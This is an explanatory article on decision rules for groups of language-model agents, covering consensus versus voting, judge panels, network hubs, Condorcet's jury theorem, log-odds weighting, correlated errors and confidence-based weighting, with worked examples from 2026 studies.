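Requiring unanimity gives every agent a veto, but the veto has little effect if agents give in too easily. In debates about legal questions, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally worked better than voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters, while voting worked better for models with about eight billion. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or most prominent line of argument, even when it was wrong. An agent can therefore lead a group to its own answer by speaking first, even though the rules give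 it no extra weight. Voting reduces this risk if the agents work independently beforehand.

Kaesberg and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to rise as they added agents but fell slightly as they added rounds of discussion before a vote.

### Panels of model judges

Developers also use panels of language models to grade other models' work. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models could interview a client and write a legal memo. The judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the final score was the median of their scores. As in the earlier budget example, the judge that gives the highest score cannot raise the median by scoring even higher.

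A judge does not score models made by its own developer. This avoids a conflict of interest but leaves only two judges for those models. The panel then takes the mean of the two scores, so a change in either judge's score moves the result by half as much. The five highest-ranked models all came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so none of them had a three-judge median to limit the effect of one extreme score.

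Medians can also mislead if judges use their scales differently. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) gives an example from a panel of four models that judged how likely actions were to succeed in a wargame. Each judge set a difficulty, which makes success less likely, and a bonus, which makes it more likely:

| | Difficulty | Bonus | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 14 | 3 | 50% |
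| Judge 2 | 11 | 3 | 65% |
| Judge 3 | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| Judge 4 | 12 | 6 | 75% |

Judges 2 and 3 expect the same chance of success because their bonuses offset the large difference between their difficulties. Taking the median difficulty and the median bonus separately gives a pair of numbers that no judge proposed. The panel instead converted each judge's numbers into a probability and took the median probability. The two methods gave different difficulties in 307 of 378 rulings. As with utilities, the group has to put the judges' numbers on a common scale before combining them.

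Some panels combine probabilities so that each judge has something close to a veto. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) takes the probabilities that six small models assign to each possible grade and combines them with a weighted geometric mean. Like the Nash product, this method multiplies the numbers, so one value near zero can outweigh several high ones. Liu and colleagues chose it because it rewards agreement, but they warn about this weakness.

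Suppose five judges give a grade of 4 a probability of 0.6 and a grade of 2 a probability of 0.3. The sixth gives them 0.0001 and 0.9. With equal weights, the ordinary average favours a grade of 4, by 0.50 to 0.40. The geometric mean favours a grade of 2 by about 2.6 to 1, because

(0.6/0.3)⁵ × (0.0001/0.9) ≈ 0.0036,

which is well below 1.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the judges' log probabilities. These have no lower limit, so one judge can outweigh any number of others by reporting a probability close enough to zero. The geometric mean therefore allows the dominance that Zhao and colleagues warned about, even though every judge has the same weight and reports ordinary probabilities. Adding a small constant to each probability, as Liu and colleagues do, limits how much one judge can lower the sum.

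Liu and colleagues found signs of this problem in a test of translation quality. On a five-point scale, the grades from a panel with learned weights correlated at only 0.04 with human grades. Keeping only the two best judges and retraining the panel raised the correlation to 0.16, slightly above the 0.14 for the best single judge. Liu and colleagues identify one weak model as particularly harmful, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the learned weights already gave it almost no influence and the smaller panel also left out three other judges.

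### Lead agents and network position

A lead agent that directs many others may receive their views through intermediate agents. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) considers a tree of agents whose votes pass upwards to a root. The root can find the true majority if each branch passes on its vote count. If branches report only their winners, the root can get it wrong, as in the earlier example of five agents deciding in two blocks.

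A lead agent may also control which agents take part. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes "secretaries" that can switch off agents who do not go along with the emerging consensus. Such a secretary could turn a minority into a majority by removing the minority's opponents, without having extra weight in the vote.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied how much influence an agent gains from its position in a network. Groups of seven agents judged whether claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true or false. In a star-shaped network, six agents reported to a hub, whose final judgement became the group's decision.

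Let yᵢ be 1 if agent i thinks the claim is false and 0 if it thinks the claim is true, and let pᵢ be the agent's stated confidence. With the hub as agent 0, the group calculates

s = [αp₀y₀ + (1 − α)(p₁y₁ + … + p₆y₆)] / [αp₀ + (1 − α)(p₁ + … + p₆)]

and judges the claim false if s is at least 1/2. The parameter α controls how much the hub relies on its own judgement. If all seven agents are equally confident, the formula gives the hub the following influence. The last column shows how often GPT-4o hubs were right.

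| α | Hub's share of the weight | Opponents needed to overrule the hub | Hub's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | The hub's own view has no weight | 69% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 4 of 6 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4 of 6 | 77% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 5 of 6 | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | Cannot be overruled | 77% |

When α is 0.75, the hub's view counts as much as three other agents' views. The hub can then prevail against four of the six other agents, but not against five. If all the agents are equally confident, an α above 6/7 would let the hub overrule the other six every time.

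Accuracy was highest at 0.75 for all three models, so giving the hub extra influence seems to have helped. However, Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors were below nine percentage points, so some of the differences in accuracy may be due to chance. The hub also read the other agents' reports before stating its view, so those agents could influence it even when the formula gave them no weight.

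The hub can gain more influence by stating higher confidence. At an α of 0.75, a hub that is more than twice as confident as the other six agents are on average outweighs all six combined. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may partly reflect an assertive style rather than its chance of being right. Stated confidence can therefore distort the result much as exaggerated utilities do, even without any intent to mislead.

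Han and colleagues also tested groups in which half the agents below the hub used GPT-4o and the other half used GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 82% with GPT-4o as the hub and 77% with GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 hub's decisions matched the GPT-3.5 agents' 81% of the time and the GPT-4o agents' 69% of the time, although the GPT-4o agents were more often right. A hub may favour agents that reason as it does, which would make the group less diverse in practice than its membership suggests.

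Removing the hub did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. When all seven agents exchanged judgements with one another over several rounds, GPT-4o's accuracy at the same α was 85%, compared with 82% in the star, and GPT-3.5's was 78%, compared with 80%. Even without a hub, groups sometimes settled on a wrong answer with high confidence. This happened more often when each agent had more neighbours and relied less on its own judgement.

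## Giving more accurate agents more weight

When all members of a group want the correct answer, as in the multiple-choice tests of the previous section, we can judge their voting rule by how often it gives that answer. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) describe a literature that judges group decisions this way. Critch's machine also gave more weight to accurate agents, but its principals had different goals, so losing weight left them worse off. When everyone has the same goal, letting one agent overrule the rest can be best for them all.

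### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is about a group that answers a yes-or-no question by simple majority. It assumes that:

- each voter has the same probability p of being right
- the voters are independent, so knowing whether one is right tells us nothing about whether another is
- both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand.

With an odd number of voters n, the majority is right with probability

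P(n) = the sum of C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, for every h from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where h is the number of voters who are right and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters from n. If p is above 1/2, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1. If p is below 1/2, it falls towards 0.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, about 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. Feld and Grofman report that the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the group grows when voters differ in accuracy, as long as their average accuracy is above 50%.

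### The best weights for independent voters

A simple majority is often not the best rule when some voters are more accurate than others. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of five voters, two who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one of the two best voters. The group is right 92.7% of the time if it follows the best two when they agree and lets the majority of the other three decide when they don't.

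To find the best rule in general, suppose that the voters in set A say yes and those in set B say no, and that voter i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is correct. If the correct answer is yes, everyone in A is right and everyone in B is wrong. Because the voters are independent, we can multiply their probabilities, so the chance of seeing these votes is

(the product of pᵢ over A) × (the product of 1 − pᵢ over B).

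If the correct answer is no, the chance is

(the product of 1 − pᵢ over A) × (the product of pᵢ over B).

The group should say yes if the first number is larger. Dividing both by the product of 1 − pᵢ over all the voters leaves the comparison in the form that Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, use:

the product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over A > the product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over B.

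Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The best rule is therefore a weighted majority vote in which voter i has a weight of

wᵢ = ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

Statisticians call these weights log odds. Nitzan and Paroush arrived at them in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman also arrived at them.

| Accuracy | Weight | Agreeing 60% voters needed to outvote it |
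|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 8 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 12 |

A voter who is right half the time has zero weight. One who is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so the group should count that voter's vote for the other side. If one answer is more likely beforehand, the group adds the log odds of that answer to its side and leaves the voters' weights unchanged. For example, an answer with a prior probability of 90% starts with 2.20.

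Shapley and Grofman point out that a voter's best weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its power also depends on everyone else's weights, so the same weight can make a voter a dictator in one group and give it no influence in another.

### When one agent should decide alone

In any weighted vote, an agent whose weight exceeds the combined weight of the others always wins. When the log-odds weights give one agent that much weight, the best rule is a dictatorship.

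Suppose one expert is right 95% of the time and seven other agents are each right 60% of the time. The expert's weight is 2.94 and the others' weights total 2.84, so the group should follow the expert even if all seven disagree. An eighth such agent would raise the others' total to 3.24, enough to overrule the expert if they are unanimous. The expert has a 53% chance of being right when all seven disagree with it, but only a 43% chance when all eight do.

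The eighth agent makes almost no difference to accuracy, because all eight oppose the expert in only about one decision in 700. Following the expert except in those cases is right 95.02% of the time, compared with 95% for always following it. A simple majority of the nine is right only 81% of the time, so in this group, making the expert a dictator loses much less accuracy than giving every agent an equal vote.

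The best rule can also make a dictator of an agent who is not very accurate. In another example from Shapley and Grofman, three voters are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The third has a weight of 0.85 and the other two have 0.61 together, so the third should decide alone. The decision is then right 70% of the time, compared with 67% under a majority vote. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is right 72% of the time.

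*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) compares how often the best rule is to follow a panel's best member and how often it is to follow a simple majority. Under some assumptions about how expertise varies within a panel, following the best member is far more likely to be optimal, especially in large panels. Many rules fall between these two extremes. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when each kind is best, taking into account the advisers' competence and the decision-maker's own preferences and biases.

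All of this assumes the group knows how accurate each agent is. If the supposed expert in the group of eight is right only 60% of the time, the group will be too, although a majority of the other seven would be right 71% of the time. A track record can also overstate an agent's accuracy. An agent with 20 correct answers out of 20 has an observed accuracy of 100%, and so gets infinite weight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which lowers the estimated accuracy to 21/22 and the weight to 3.04.

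### Questions with several answers

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the log-odds weights to questions with K possible answers. (The first version appeared in October 2025.) They shuffle the labels of the answers, so that an agent who is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the K − 1 wrong labels. For an agent with accuracy x, a vote for an answer is then (K − 1)x/(1 − x) times as likely if that answer is correct as if some other particular answer is. The best weight is the logarithm of this ratio:

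w = ln[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)].

With two answers, this is the earlier formula. If all the agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and plurality is the best rule. This is usually the case when a system runs several copies of one model, provided the copies' errors are independent.

The more agents answer, the more accurate one of them must be to deserve to decide alone. The table shows the accuracy required when the others are each right 60% of the time.

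| Number of other agents | Two answers | Four answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 96.8% |
| 7 | 94.5% | 99.99% |

When a question has four possible answers, three agents who are each right 60% of the time and agree with each other should overrule an expert who is right 95% of the time. Independent agents who are wrong usually pick different wrong answers, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be on a yes-or-no question.

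Developers often have no answer key from which to measure each model's accuracy. Ai and colleagues therefore estimate it from how often the models agree. With two answers and independent errors, agents i and j agree at a rate

aᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)(1 − xⱼ), which gives 2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2xᵢ − 1)(2xⱼ − 1).

Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, agents 1 and 3 agree 66%, and agents 2 and 3 agree 62%. The values of 2aᵢⱼ − 1 are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2x₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so agent 1 is right 90% of the time, assuming it does better than chance. The same steps give 80% for agent 2 and 70% for agent 3. But if two agents share errors, they agree more often than independent agents of the same accuracy would, and this method gives both too much weight.

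Ai and colleagues tested the estimated weights on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. In one test, UltraFeedback, the models had to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In another, ARMMAN, they had to predict which women were likely to drop out of a maternal health programme.

| Test | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (2 answers) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
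| MMLU (4 answers) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (2 answers) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models on each test, the estimated weights beat majority voting in 47 of 48 cases.

On MMLU, the group did worse than GPT-4o alone, which the theory doesn't predict. GPT-4o was right 91% of the time and Qwen 89%, so their best weights are about 3.4 and 3.2. Adding to these two even one model that was right a third of the time should have made the weighted group more accurate than GPT-4o. Errors in the estimated weights may partly explain the result, but it also suggests that the models made the same mistakes. When Ai and colleagues used eight models instead of four, accuracy fell slightly on all three tests, although additional voters never make a group less accurate when errors are independent and the weights are correct.

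### Shared errors

Language models learn from similar data, so a question that misleads one is likely to mislead others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, use a simple formula to show why this weakens the jury theorem. Suppose n agents are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two agents' successes is ρ. The variance of the share of agents who are right is

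[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so the share of agents who are right settles close to p. When ρ stays positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. By this measure, n correlated agents are worth only n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones:

| Agents | Independent agents they are worth, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
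| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Lundberg (2017) notes that the jury theorem still holds if the average correlation between votes falls to zero as the group grows, and that negative correlation can even help.

Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs so that errors may be shared within a bloc but are independent between blocs. The group finds the best rule within each bloc, works out how accurate the bloc is under that rule, and gives the bloc the log-odds weight for that accuracy. In the earlier example, eight agents who were each right 60% of the time could overrule an expert who was right 95% of the time. If those eight are four copies each of two models, and copies always agree, they amount to two voters with a combined weight of 0.81, so the expert should prevail even if all eight vote the other way.

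When voters' judgments are not independent, unanimity can also be a sign that they are wrong. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. A majority vote is right 81% of the time. But the three can agree only if they are all wrong, so a group that reverses unanimous votes and otherwise follows the majority is right 82% of the time. With three separate trios of this kind, a majority of all nine voters is right 88.6% of the time, while a vote within each trio followed by a vote among the trios is right 90.5% of the time. No set of fixed weights can reproduce such a two-stage rule.

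### Overturning a mistaken majority

Three studies from 2026 try to identify when a majority of models is wrong. They use more information than the final answers.

Yang and colleagues compare the agents' reasoning where it diverges. They divide each agent's reasoning into steps and merge similar steps into a tree. At each fork, an auditing model sees the steps the agents shared and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples in which the correct branch was sometimes the less popular one.

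The experiments used groups of three agents running small Llama and Qwen models, with three to eight billion parameters. Across four tests and four systems for organizing the agents, auditing raised accuracy by an average of about 3.2 percentage points over majority voting. Asking a model to judge the complete answers did slightly worse than majority voting in three of the four systems.

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the auditor picked the right answer in 65.4% of cases where only a minority had found it, but rejected 2.7% of correct majorities. At these rates, auditing helps unless correct majorities are more than 24 times as common as correct minorities. This may be why auditing gained 3.3 to 4.1 points on GSM8K with the weakest model and only 0.4 to 0.7 with the strongest. Auditing cannot help when no agent has found the answer.

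In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions independently and then debated them for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. *Minority Sentinel* attributes this to shared errors, but independent errors could produce the same figure. If three independent agents are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the lone agent is right in 25% of splits.

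He and colleagues then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict when the lone agent was right. Its inputs included how often agents had changed their minds, how much support each side's arguments had received, and GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning. The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points from majority voting's 74.3%. That gain may be overstated, because they chose a separate threshold for overturning the majority on each of the six tests, using the same predictions that they scored. The best single threshold for all six tests raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

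GPT-4o did worse as a judge of the same debates. It overturned 70 majorities correctly and 94 wrongly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. The classifier also had the advantage of acting only when its confidence passed a threshold, while GPT-4o had to rule on every split.

In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) let uncertain voters pass on part of their votes. They took 128 answers to each question from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and treated each of 16 groups of eight answers as a voter. Each voter keeps a share α of its vote for its own most common answer. The share is 1 if all eight answers agree and shrinks as they become more varied. The rest of the vote goes to voters with similar written reasoning, who keep some and pass on the rest in the same way until the whole vote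 has settled on answers.

Delegation answered 42.2% of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 40.7% for majority voting. Its lead was 2.2 percentage points on questions where fewer than 12 of the 16 voters agreed. Delegation achieved both gains without an answer key or any training.

Sakai and colleagues derive when a minority of m voters can overturn a majority of k. Suppose that every majority voter keeps a share α₁ of its vote and sends a fraction λ₁ of the rest to the minority, while α₂ and λ₂ are the corresponding figures for minority voters. The minority wins when

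(k + m) × [λ₁(1 − α₁)/α₁ − λ₂(1 − α₂)/α₂] > k − m.

On one philosophy question, ten voters chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated arguments, and they sent more than half of their delegated votes to the six. The left side of the condition is about 5.4 and the right side is 4, so the condition predicts that the minority wins, as it did in the experiment. For questions decided between the two most popular answers, the condition predicted the outcome 96.5% of the time.

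Under the same formula, delegation can let one voter override fifteen. Suppose fifteen voters choose A but each keeps 40% of their vote, sends 36% to the lone supporter of B, and passes the other 24% to others among the fifteen. The supporter of B keeps everything. The votes circulating among the fifteen are eventually split in the same 40 to 36 ratio, so A ends up with 15 × 40/76 = 7.9 votes and B with 8.1. This outcome is good if the lone voter is consistent because it is right, but the rule has no way to check that.

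### Confidence as a weight

An agent that is usually right may still be unsure about a particular question. A group could therefore ask each agent how confident it is and use the answer in place of p in the log-odds formula. This works well if the agents are independent and their confidence is accurate, so that, for example, they are right 90% of the time when they say they are 90% confident.

Overconfidence can give an agent far too much weight. An agent that is right 60% of the time but claims to be 99% sure gets a weight of 4.60 instead of 0.41, enough to outvote eleven equally accurate agents who report their confidence honestly. If it claims to be 100% sure, it gets infinite weight and becomes the dictator for that question unless another agent claims the same. Capping stated confidence at 90% would limit any agent's weight to 2.20, but would also underweight agents who have good reason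 to be surer.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues measured how agents' confidence changes during debates. Groups of three, five or seven agents, running open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families, worked on questions in fields such as medicine, finance and ethics. In most debates, the agents first answered alone, then read one another's answers, explanations and confidence scores for up to four more rounds.

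| | Debates that ended correctly | Debates that ended wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in confidence, in points | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Average final confidence | 93.1% | 89.3% |

Confidence rose almost twice as much in failed debates as in successful ones. Taken at face value, the final averages would give agents a weight of 2.60 in successful debates and 2.13 in failed ones, or about 82% as much. These averages come from different debates, so we can't use them to work out how often the most confident agent in a group is wrong. But when that agent is wrong, it could override a correct majority. If a mistaken agent claims to be 95% sure and two correct agents say 75%, the mistaken agent wins by 2.94 to 2.20.

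Pitre and colleagues advise against using confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop a debate. They recommend that a supervisor check the evidence for competing answers instead of following the majority. The group overrode a correct minority and ended with a wrong answer in 11% of debates with three agents and 18% of debates with seven.

Sakai and colleagues found that their model's confidence predicted its accuracy slightly worse than chance. They asked the model for the probability that each of its answers was true, then compared these probabilities with the answer key. A correct answer received a higher probability than a wrong one only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The voters in the most confident quarter were right 32% of the time, compared with 35% for all voters. Sakai and colleagues think this may be specific to their model, which was small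 and set to give unusually varied answers.

The consistency of the model's answers was a much better guide to who was right. The most consistent quarter of voters were right 59% of the time, and a correct voter was more consistent than a wrong one 70% of the time. But a model can also repeat the same mistake. On one engineering question, seven voters chose the right answer and seven chose the same wrong one. Those who chose the wrong answer were more consistent, so delegation picked it.
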